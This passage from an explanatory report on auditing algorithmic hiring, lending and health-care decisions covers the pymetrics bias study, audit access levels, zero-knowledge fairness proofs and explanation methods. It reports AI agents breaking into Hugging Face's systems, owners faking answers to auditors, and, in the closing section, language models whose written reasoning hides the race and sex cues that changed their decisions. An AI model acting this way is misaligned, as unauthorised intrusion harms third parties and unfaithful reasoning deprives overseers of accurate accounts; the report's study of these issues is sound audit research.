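The correction deals with the flukes that are expected when researchers run hundreds of tests. Even if all 772 positions treated Black applicants fairly, about 19 of them would reach a z of 1.96 by luck. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the tests from the smallest p-value to the largest. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The limit for the smallest p-value is 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the limit for the second smallest is twice that, and so on. The last test in the list that falls below its limit counts as significant, and so does every test before it. This aims to keep flukes to about one in twenty of the significant results.

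The corrected figure of 10.6% is the right one for the vendor as a whole. An investigator examining a single position has less reason to correct for the other 771, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement.

The method could inflate the numbers because it compares each group with whichever group did best in that position, and a group may do best partly by luck. But Hispanic applicants went through the same comparison in almost as many positions, and only six of them showed adverse impact against Hispanic applicants after correction. Luck of this kind is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 82.

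The affected positions were popular, so although they made up only about a tenth of the tested positions, they received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Among Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one affected position. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives 26% as the share of applicants, but in the paper 26% is the share of applications.) If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

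Stanford HAI illustrates the effect of pooling with a hypothetical tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely recommends them for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. In the real data, such patterns were far from cancelling out, since Black applicants still had the lowest pooled rate of the four groups. But the moderate overall gap hid severe gaps in some positions, and grouping the positions by occupation did little to reveal them. In computer and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.809, which is a pass, although one position in six showed adverse impact against them.

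Grouping applicants by both race and sex showed more adverse impact. Of the applications from Black women, 43.8% went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, compared with 35.4% for Black men. Some of the increase may come from splitting the applicants into more groups, which raises the chance that one of them has an unusually high rate. For women as a whole, only 1.75% of positions showed adverse impact.

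### How far can these figures be trusted?

The largest gap in the data is race, which is missing for 59.8% of applicants because some chose not to state it and some employers did not allow pymetrics to ask. Published hiring audits in New York City are also missing demographic data. Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, so the 10.6% refers to 772 of the 1,746 positions. They expect their results to understate the total adverse impact, because they could not count affected people who did not state their race or affected positions that were too small to test. That seems right for the total, but the percentage could be too high or too low, since people who state their race may play or apply differently from people who don't.

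The figures do not show that anyone broke the law. Adverse impact can start an investigation, but Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted job performance, and they didn't know what employers did with the recommendations. They also applied an American standard to a global business. About 42% of the employers' accounts were outside North America, and the most common city in the data was London.

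The researchers obtained the data because pymetrics agreed to share them. Under the agreement, the company could review a paper for 30 days before publication and demand the removal of its confidential information, but it could not edit or block the findings. If the findings were negative, pymetrics could start fixing the problems at once and have the paper record its efforts. These terms are generous, and Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith that to their knowledge no other independent team had been given this kind of access to a hiring vendor.

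But the agreement, set to expire at the end of 2025, also barred the researchers from sharing the data and required them to delete everything within 24 hours of expiry. Anyone who wants to check the results would have to ask the company for the data again. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they recommend that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

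### Can outcomes reveal harms other than gaps between groups?

The data unusually included an anonymous identifier that followed each applicant from one employer to the next, so Bommasani and colleagues could look for people who were rejected everywhere they applied. Among applicants to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, four unrelated decisions would all go against someone only about 3% of the time. The 3% is rough because some positions are much harder to get than others, but a baseline that used each position's own rate also showed that the decisions were linked. Applicants' game results stayed on file for 330 days, and 42 models served more than one employer, so a second application often had little chance of a different result.

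By contrast, when Bommasani and colleagues analysed the applications that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent to 108 companies, they found about as many complete failures as independent decisions would produce. This comparison is looser, since they had to treat several similar invented résumés as one person, and those companies used a mix of human and automated screening.

The researchers then used the models to estimate what would have happened if people had applied everywhere, which no records could have shown. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run their game results through 495 models, which it could do for 939 of them. Each of the 939 would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. When the researchers limited applications to the kinds of jobs that similar people had applied for, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk that all of them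 would fail below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough. An impact ratio can't reveal this harm, because the people affected may have no protected attribute in common.

### How had the same vendor passed an audit?

In 2020 pymetrics paid a team of computer scientists at Northeastern University to audit its screening product. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) concluded that the company had passed. Four of its eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the paper states that they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

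The auditors took some steps to protect their independence. They published Northeastern University's contract online. It names pymetrics as the sponsor of the research, and the company paid the university the full amount as a grant before the auditors delivered any findings. The auditors did not tell the company which tests they planned, and they kept the right to publish bad results after giving it 30 days to fix the problems.

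They also had access that few outsiders get. They read the source code and eight of the notebooks in which the company's data scientists build models. One was a blank template and the other seven were from completed projects, but only one of those came with its data.

The audit concerned a check that pymetrics ran before launching a model. For each model, the company assembled a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, with equal numbers from each protected group. It ran the model on these players and calculated the impact ratio with cut-offs at the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores. If the ratio was below 0.8 at either cut-off, the data scientist had to find a different model or abandon the project.

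Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the code calculated the ratio correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They then acted as a dishonest client and supplied manipulated data about its employees, but could not get a biased model past the check. Nothing in the software prevented a careless or malicious data scientist from skipping the check, but each model also had to go through a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a colleague.

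The auditors examined one weakness at length. When a player skipped a game, pymetrics filled in the median result, and some groups skipped games more often than others. But when the auditors filled in the missing results in other ways, the model they tested still passed at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile.

The company's check worked as described, yet dozens of its positions showed adverse impact. Both findings can be true because the check used past players, while Bommasani and colleagues counted real applicants. Suppose a bank's model recommends 50% of the white players in the bias group and 45% of the Black players, a ratio of 0.90. The white people who then apply to the bank resemble its current staff more closely than white players in general do, so the model recommends 60% of them and still 45% of the Black applicants. The ratio falls to 0.75, although the model is the same.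 The company also used the bias group to choose between candidate models, so the chosen model was likely to look slightly better on those players than on new people.

Wilson and colleagues knew about this risk and wrote that they could not directly audit whether the bias group was representative of job seekers, because it contained only people who had applied to past clients and answered an optional survey. Pymetrics told them that over 75% of players completed the survey. In the later data, only 40.2% of applicants had a recorded race, perhaps because the 75% figure excluded people whose prospective employers did not allow the question.

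The auditors also inspected only seven completed projects and could rerun the check on data from just one, while pymetrics had more than 600 active projects between January and October 2020. By agreement, they did not question the four-fifths rule or look at combinations of race and sex, where the later study found some of the largest disparities.

These limits are easy to overlook. The summary of *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the full report by the auditors Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, refers readers to them, but it also confirms that the company's process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". A client could easily read that as a statement about its own applicants. As late as 2025, *Can AI be Accountable?* presented the audit as an example of accountable AI done well. Bana told Smith that she had expected the company's algorithms to be an example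 of best practice, and that buyers who read that a product has been audited tend to take the claim at face value.

The company said that after launch it tested models again on the actual applicants and replaced any that failed. Wilson and colleagues considered this a reasonable safeguard against an unrepresentative bias group, but had agreed not to audit it. The later results show that this retesting did not prevent adverse impact, though it may have ended some cases sooner.

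Nobody has established what caused the disparities. Bana says her guess is that the games pick up behaviour that acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone close to the poverty line may approach risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. She also suspects that the models learned from workforces that were not very diverse. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics had developed its models, so they could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the same employers equally well.

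## What does an auditor gain from seeing more than outcomes?

Outcome figures can show that a gap exists and how wide it is, but a lender, a regulator or a refused applicant will usually want to know more. The researchers who found adverse impact in dozens of pymetrics positions could not say what had caused it. Suppose an auditor has found that Harbour Credit approves 60% of men and 42% of women. The auditor still doesn't know why the rates differ, whether a less discriminatory model would predict repayment about as well, or whether Harbour wronged Ana Reyes in particular. Nor can the auditor be sure that Harbour gave it the same answers it gives real applicants.

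### Which access would settle which question?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes levels of access by what they allow an auditor to do. With black-box access, the auditor can only query the model and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the intermediate values it computes between input and output), and train the model further to see how it changes. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as some activations but no weights. Outside-the-box access can include the company's data, code, documents and the results of its own tests.

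Outside-the-box access is separate from the other levels and does not sit above them. An auditor could inspect every weight in Harbour's model without learning whose decisions Harbour had trained it to imitate, or read all the training data without ever submitting an application. For Harbour, the open questions and the levels match up roughly as follows:

| Open question | Access that would help most | What the auditor would do |
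|---|---|---|
| Why do women get fewer loans? | Outside-the-box | Trace the penalty for dental hygienists to the old loan officers' decisions |
| Is there a less discriminatory model? | Outside-the-box | Train other models on Harbour's data, then compare their gaps and their accuracy |
| Did Harbour wrong Reyes? | Her file, and black-box access to the version of the model that scored her | Change her occupation and rerun the application |
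| Are the answers genuine? | White-box, or the letters that real applicants received | Check that the model's internal values fit the input, or compare the letters with the answers given to the auditor |

Black-box queries can partly answer the first question. If the auditor changes "dental hygienist" to "electrician" in a hundred applications and the scores rise, occupation affects the score. But the auditor has to think of testing occupation, and the result does not show whether the penalty reflects the loan officers' habits or a real difference in repayment. To separate the two, the auditor needs the training data and the repayment records, although repayment records exist only for people Harbour approved.

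The third question is partly about facts and partly about standards. Rerunning the application might prove that Reyes would have got the loan if she had been an electrician, but someone would still have to decide whether her occupation was an improper reason to refuse her.

Much of Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access concerns large general-purpose models, in which auditors look for rare and dangerous behaviour among more possible inputs than anyone could try. Black-box tests can find such behaviour, but no finite number of them can prove that there is none. Casper and colleagues also point out that a system may pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing those biases.

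In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on the draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but later evidence favours Google's side on one narrow point, the size of a gap between groups.

### How much does deeper access improve a measurement?

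In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much an auditor gains from access to the model, more queries and more computing power. They trained 1,650 small neural networks on artificial data to make yes-or-no decisions from five inputs, one of which marked group membership. During training they rewarded some networks for treating the two groups differently and penalised others for it, which produced a wide range of gaps between the groups. They then measured each network's true gap on 10,000 cases so they could score an auditor's estimate against it.

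The auditor was itself a neural network. It learned to estimate gaps from 1,155 of the networks, and Goyal and colleagues tested it on 253 that it had never seen. For each estimate it received the answers to between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group. At the lowest level of access it saw only the predictions. Higher levels added the raw score behind each prediction, and then the network's three hidden layers, where the intermediate calculations take place. The researchers measured computing power as the size of the auditor's own network, which ranged from 500 to 200,000 parameters, and they tried the three resources in combination:

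| Resource increased | Reduction in the average error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Number of queries (for auditors with at least 10,000 parameters) | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Size of the auditor's network | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Depth of access | 0.01 to 0.03 |

A reduction of 0.10 brings the estimate 10 percentage points closer to the truth. That matters a lot to an auditor checking whether Harbour's 18-point gap is real, but an improvement of one to three points would seldom change the verdict. With 100 queries and a large network, the auditor was already quite accurate when it saw only predictions.

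The explanation lies in what a gap is. It is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain everything the auditor needs, and the main source of error is that a small sample may be unrepresentative. Suppose an auditor simply subtracts one group's approval rate from the other's, with both rates near 50% and n queries divided equally between the groups. The typical error is then about 1/√n, which is 0.5 for 4 queries, 0.1 for 100 and 0.01 for 10,000. Reading the hidden layers adds no applicants to the sample. (A trained auditor does better than plain subtraction with few queries because it has learned what typical models look like.)

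These results come from tiny models with five inputs, artificial data and a single fairness measure, so the exact figures should not be applied to a real lender. The simulated auditor also learned from more than a thousand models whose gaps were known, an advantage no real auditor has. The pymetrics check was undermined because its test population differed from the people who later applied. The experiment avoids this problem because Goyal and colleagues used the same distribution for the auditor's queries and the true gap. An auditor who queries Harbour's model with the wrong mix of applicants will precisely measure the gap for the wrong population, however many queries the contract allows.

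In a second task, the auditor had to judge whether a reported answer was the model's response to the query or to some other input. The researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this. Auditors who saw only the predictions did no better than chance, regardless of their size or number of queries. Access made the most difference here, and more queries helped little until the auditor could see more than the prediction.

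An auditor who sees only a "yes" or "no" can't tell a false answer from a true one, because the answer alone doesn't show which application produced it. Internal values contain traces of the application, particularly in the layer nearest the input, and an owner would find it harder to fake several layers consistently than to change one word. The task, however, rested on the assumption that these values came from the model under audit. Connecting the auditor to a different model would be another kind of fraud, which requires other safeguards.

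The two tasks are linked, because an auditor learns nothing from 10,000 queries if the owner invents the replies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could trade one resource for another, such as more queries in place of access to internals. This trade seems good for an auditor measuring a gap, provided that something else guarantees honest answers. For Harbour, letters from a few hundred real applicants might provide that guarantee. In a third task, detecting false replies from four large language models, access again mattered most, but nearly all the benefit came from the first hidden layer that the auditor could see.

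### How did records reveal the cause of a bias in health care?

Neither task involved finding out why a gap existed. The best-known example of doing so comes from American hospitals, which use software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Their main sample contained 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

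A comparison of selection rates would not have raised concern for Black patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the software selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have calculated an impact ratio of about 0.63 for white patients and might have investigated the software for bias against them.

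The software would also have passed an accuracy test. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, and Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

The researchers could go further because they had linked each score to the patient's insurance claims and medical record, including diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

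The claims showed that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach even for the insured, and that distrust and doctors' biases may reduce its use further. The software, which did not use race as an input, predicted cost correctly, but cost understated how ill Black patients were. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, call this "competently predicting the wrong thing" and argue that every audit should examine who chose the objective and which alternatives they considered.

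The researchers made this diagnosis by knowing which inputs the model received, what its makers had built it to predict, and how ill the patients were. They did not need an explanation from the model or a reading of its weights. The decisive access was what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box. Black-box queries would have been a poor substitute, because changing the inputs of invented patients doesn't show how ill real patients are.

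The same records allowed the researchers to look for a less discriminatory alternative. They trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted, and compared the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%:

| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
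| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A hospital that switched from the first model to the third would nearly double the share of Black patients in the programme and reach more illness, but it would miss some of the most expensive patients. Whether that is a loss depends on the programme's purpose, but the hospital can at least use the table to compare the options.

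The study's most quoted finding is that the Black share of patients above the automatic threshold would rise from 17.7% to 46.5% if the bias disappeared. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Ragnedda and Ruiu present 46.5% as what a closer measure of need would have achieved. That is probably too optimistic, because the best of the retrained models reached only 26.7%. The simulation could use each patient's actual health, which a model has to predict.

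Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tested a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The paper describes a rollout only as a future goal.

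New York's health and financial services departments reacted at once, writing in October 2019 to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The letter named the product as Impact Pro and told the company either to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

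UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed that the model was highly predictive of cost, which was true but did not answer the criticism. It added that the score was only one element alongside the doctor's knowledge of the patient. The researchers' records make it possible to check this second point at one hospital. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, so doctors there corrected little of the bias, if any. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, told Fierce Healthcare that the study covered only one medical centre and that good practice is to use more than cost data. The manufacturer's replication resolves her first objection for the scores, but it doesn't show how other hospitals used them.

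An auditor may not need records on this scale. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, returned to the same problem with a method for choosing the least biased outcome to predict. It used only 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available. But those records still had to include measures of illness, because an auditor could not have learned from cost data alone, in any quantity, that cost was the wrong target.

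### Does an auditor's access have to be public?

Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish the hospital's records, which contained protected health information, so they released their code and a set of artificial records instead. Nothing stopped them from publishing their findings. Confidential data and confidential findings are different things, and an auditor can accept the first without accepting the second. Several arrangements allow a company to keep its model and data from the public while someone checks them:

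| Arrangement | What it can establish | What outsiders must still trust | Use in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential inspection | Whatever the inspector has the skill and permission to find | The inspector, and the completeness of the records | Ordinary in American bank supervision, limited in other fields |
| Secure hardware | That an agreed program ran on the data supplied | The chip's manufacturer, and the data | Commercially available |
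| Zero-knowledge proof | That a hidden model meets a numerical test | The choice of test, the data, and that the company really uses this model | Research prototypes |
| Spot checks on the owner's figures | That a claimed figure is close to the truth | That the sample is representative and the model has not changed | Theory |

Bank examiners already see a great deal in confidence. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) describes how American banks send examiners or outside validators their validation reports and test results and, "not infrequently", the model's weights and the underlying customer data. It argues that this process is slow and that every transfer creates another place from which secrets can leak. Uddin and colleagues propose a replacement, so they have some reason to dwell on the present system's faults, but their account shows that white-box and outside-the-box access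 can be routine without being public.

Researchers have fewer rights. In the EU, the Digital Services Act entitles vetted researchers to request unpublished data from very large online platforms and search engines, but not from lenders or hiring vendors. The procedure for these requests opened in October 2025. Elsewhere, researchers mostly depend on a company's consent, as the pymetrics team did.

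A company may agree to an investigation only under tight conditions, even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, the only external investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report. That investigation was not about bias, but an auditor of Harbour's model who accepted similar terms could easily miss the penalty for dental hygienists.

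Casper and colleagues describe safeguards that would protect a company's secrets without limiting what auditors can investigate. One is an interface through which auditors can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy its weights, which the paper calls "de facto white-box" access. Auditors could also develop their tests on mock versions of the model and data, then submit them to run on the real ones. Or they could work in a secure room on the company's premises. The precedent for such on-site access is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 300 or more inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Legal safeguards could follow those in financial auditing, which include binding confidentiality clauses, common professional standards and rules against conflicts of interest. The problem of designing an interface that is both flexible and leak-proof is still unsolved, because some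 combinations of internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

Secure hardware reduces the number of people who see anything. The bank runs the audit program inside a sealed part of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, and the chip issues a signed statement that this program ran. Uddin and colleagues call this method the dominant industrial one for proving compliance without revealing data. The program runs at almost normal speed, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have broken Intel's version more than once, in attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt.

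### What can a proof about a hidden model establish?

Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics rather than trust in a manufacturer. Kroll and colleagues proposed them as a way for an agency to prove that it had applied one fixed rule to everybody. For a fairness test, the owner commits to the model's weights and proves that the committed model gets a certain result.

The obvious method, proving the model's decision for each person in a test set and then comparing the groups, is extremely slow. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *FairZK* that *FairProof*, an earlier system that certifies whether a network treats similar people similarly, took several minutes for a network with 130 parameters. Another system would have needed an estimated 343,000 seconds, or about four days, for 62,000 parameters. Their own method took 343 seconds for 47 million parameters because it does not run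 the model on anyone's data.

They calculate an upper limit on the gap from the weights and two summary facts about the applicants. For each input, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Δ is the furthest that any value lies from its group's average. For logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, the limit is:

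gap ≤ ¼ |w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …| + ½ (|w₁|Δ₁ + |w₂|Δ₂ + …)

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights. The owner proves that it calculated this limit correctly from the committed weights. The summary facts might come from census statistics, or from a private dataset with a proof of its own. The result holds for any group of applicants who fit those facts.

But the limit can be very loose. Suppose a model has two inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights of 2 and 1. Men and women differ by 0.1 on average in the first input and not at all in the second, and values lie up to 0.5 from their group's average. The first term is ¼ × 0.2 = 0.05 and the second is ½ × 1.5 = 0.75, so the proof shows only that the gap is at most 0.80. Zhang and colleagues found that their limits correlate closely with models' actual fairness, so the limits are useful for comparing models, but they are too loose to certify that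 a model passes a strict test.

The limit also applies to average scores, not to approvals. If every man scored 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the averages would differ by only 0.02, but a cut-off of 0.50 would approve all the men and none of the women. A regulator would have to specify a test that covers approval decisions.

Uddin and colleagues instead measured the gap on real applicants. They divided 32,768 American mortgage applications from 2022 into 32 batches and produced a proof for each batch in under four seconds. The combined gap was within 0.0029 of the true figure for the data they had held back. But the prototype lacks much of what a bank examiner would need. It selects applications using a fixed, published string of characters, and the team has not built the planned mechanism for unpredictable selection, which would stop a bank from choosing flattering cases. The system also cannot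 handle gradient-boosted trees, a type of model popular in credit scoring.

Both systems prove something about a committed model, but Reyes would also want to know that the same model refused her. Zhang and colleagues leave that to a second proof for each decision. This may be practical for small models. For a language model with 13 billion parameters, the most advanced system they cite took up to 15 minutes to prove a single output. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) reports that, in three of four categories, its method for models in use was at least a thousand times faster than proving every answer, mainly because it does not need a zero-knowledge proof for each client query.

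If the auditor can query the model but cannot make enough queries, a proof that needs fewer may help. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) analyses how an auditor can check an untrusted owner's figures. An auditor working alone needs roughly 10,000 model answers to measure an approval rate to within about one percentage point. With the owner's help, the auditor still collects 10,000 cases, but the owner reports the model's answer for each and the auditor reruns only a few hundred chosen at random. An owner who wants to shift the rate by one point has to falsify at least 1% of the answers, and 300 random checks would catch at least one false answer about 95% of the time. The auditor could repeat this for each group to check a gap in approval rates.

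Couteau and colleagues prove that, in general, the auditor must collect the full sample if it has to come from the real world. The protocol also assumes that the owner does not change the model during the audit and that the auditor gathers the cases after training ends, so that nobody can fit the model to the test.

None of these proofs can detect that the data are wrong. While testing their prototype, Uddin and colleagues found that a placeholder code in the mortgage records had been read as a real value, which distorted the fairness gap. They traced the error because it also made the proving software fail. A smaller error might have gone unnoticed, and the examiner would then have received a valid proof of a wrong number.

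## Can explanations show whether a decision was biased?

Auditors found the biases at pymetrics and in the American hospital software without explanations of individual decisions. Ana Reyes cannot do the same because she has no records of other applicants and cannot query Harbour's model. Her only evidence is the reasons given in her refusal letter.

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviews 175 articles that connect explanations with fairness. Some of these articles treat understanding a system as a precondition of its fairness, and others suggest that explanations can guarantee fairness. Deck and colleagues reject both claims, because auditors can compare approval rates without any explanation, and a decision that everybody understands may still be unfair. The more modest claim that explanations are useful evidence of bias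 may still hold.

### What would each kind of explanation reveal about a proxy?

Suppose another lender uses a simple rule. Every applicant starts with 50 points, gains one for each $1,000 of income above $40,000, loses one for each percentage point of income that goes to debt payments, and loses 12 for living in the Eastside ZIP code. The lender approves anyone with at least 40 points. Marcus Hill earns $45,000, spends 10% of it on debt payments and lives in Eastside, so he scores 33 points and gets no loan. The rule does not use race, but 80% of the applicants from Eastside are Black, compared with about 7% of the rest.

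A model simple enough to read is the most reliable kind of explanation because the explanation is the model itself. An auditor would spot the 12-point penalty at once and could work out that Hill was denied the loan because of it, since he would have had 45 points anywhere else. But the rule doesn't show who lives in Eastside. DUO's formula was equally readable and had the same limitation.

Many models are too complex to read, so developers use separate software to calculate importance scores, which estimate how much each input contributed to a result. A popular method, SHAP, borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It measures how much the expected result changes when one more input becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*,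 give the formula for input j, which in simpler notation is:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the size of that set, and v is the average result when only the inputs in brackets are known. For a rule that just adds up points, if the software treats the inputs as unrelated, the formula reduces to Hill's points minus the average applicant's points:

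| Input | Hill's points | Average points | Importance for Hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +5 | +15 | −10 |
| Debt payments | −10 | −15 | +5 |
| ZIP code | −12 | −3 | −9 |

The three importance scores add up to −14, the difference between Hill's total of 33 and the average of 47. ZIP code is almost as important as income, which should make an auditor curious. Race gets no score because it is not an input, so an auditor who only checked whether the model relied on race would find nothing.

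A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result. Hill was seven points short, so he would have got the loan with $7,000 more income, with debt payments of 3% instead of 10%, or with an address outside Eastside. All three statements are true, but only the last mentions the proxy. A lender that wants to give Hill practical advice would probably choose one of the others, since few people will move to get a loan.

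The lender could instead give the decision to a language model, a program such as ChatGPT that generates text, and ask it to write out its reasoning before it answers. The model might write that Hill's income is modest for the amount he wants to borrow. Importance scores and counterfactuals come from calculations on the model's results, but written reasoning is more of the model's output, and nothing guarantees that it lists the inputs that decided the case.

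Explanations can also be manipulated to make a model look fairer than it is. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that no method that explains a model after the fact can certify that the model's reasoning is fair.

### Why can one reason not reveal a gap between groups?

The size of a gap depends on facts about other people that Hill's explanation doesn't contain. Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 250 live in Eastside and 250 are Black. It approves 30% of applicants from Eastside and 60% of the rest. If 200 of the Black applicants live in Eastside, the lender approves 36% of Black applicants and 58% of everyone else, an impact ratio of 0.62. If Black applicants were spread evenly across the town, both rates would be 52.5%, but Hill's explanation would be the same.

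This is why Deck and colleagues object to studies that treat the low importance of a protected attribute as a guarantee of equal selection rates. Race has no importance in either version of the town, yet one has a gap of 22 percentage points and the other has none. Low importance isn't necessary for equal rates either. If groups differ on average in the inputs, a model may need to use group membership to equalise the rates. Deck and colleagues give the example of admission tests, which richer applicants can afford to train for and retake. The same test score may then predict different college results for different groups, and a model that uses group membership could assess disadvantaged applicants more accurately. So an explanation showing that race mattered does not prove that the model harmed anyone, although the law may forbid using race.

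Explanations of many decisions, taken together, can reveal more. Ferrara describes an "Equal Treatment Inspector", a second model that predicts each person's group from the importance scores alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the reasons behind the first model's decisions differ between the groups. In Hill's town it would succeed easily, because four out of five applicants with a ZIP code score of −9 are Black.

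The inspector can also catch bias that an outcome comparison misses. A model might favour a group through one input and penalise it through another, so that the approval rates match. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two approved borrowers who differ only in their group. The model counts debt more heavily against one and income more generously for the other.

But this test needs explanations of many decisions as well as each person's group, which is more information than an outcome audit uses. It would also flag a model that relied on income if the groups had different incomes, so somebody must still judge whether the input that reveals people's groups is legitimate. Explanations may also be worst for the people most at risk, since Popoola and Sheppard cite evidence that their quality is systematically lower for demographic minorities.

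### Do language models mention what influenced their decisions?

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues warned in 2023 that it often doesn't. They added irrelevant cues to test questions, for example by first showing the models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention them.

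In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) looked for the same failure in hiring. They gave language models about 120 real résumés of IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. The versions of each résumé differed only in the name and pronouns, which signalled whether the candidate was Black or white and a man or a woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

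In a bare setting, these instructions worked fairly well, and the average racial gap was at most about two percentage points in any model. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When given Meta's details and asked for a plain yes-or-no answer, three leading commercial models of the time chose Black candidates 6.6 to 8.9 points more often than white candidates with the same résumé. They chose women 2.6 to 6.1 points more often than men.

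Asking the models to reason first removed much of the racial gap. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only outstanding candidates, roughly the top 10%. The averages across the four instructions were then:

| Model | Black candidates' lead over white candidates | Women's lead over men |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.8 points | 3.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.4 points | 7.7 points |
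| GPT-4o | 4.6 points | 7.8 points |

Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity had caused the racial preference in their models, but the preference persisted at a similar size when they deleted those passages. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found the opposite preference among human employers, as had Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan in models that match résumés to job descriptions. An auditor therefore can't assume which group a model will favour.

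They then searched the reasoning for any mention of race or sex, by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found none. They also examined Claude Sonnet 4, which its developer had trained to reason before answering, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns, but its reasoning never acknowledged either factor.

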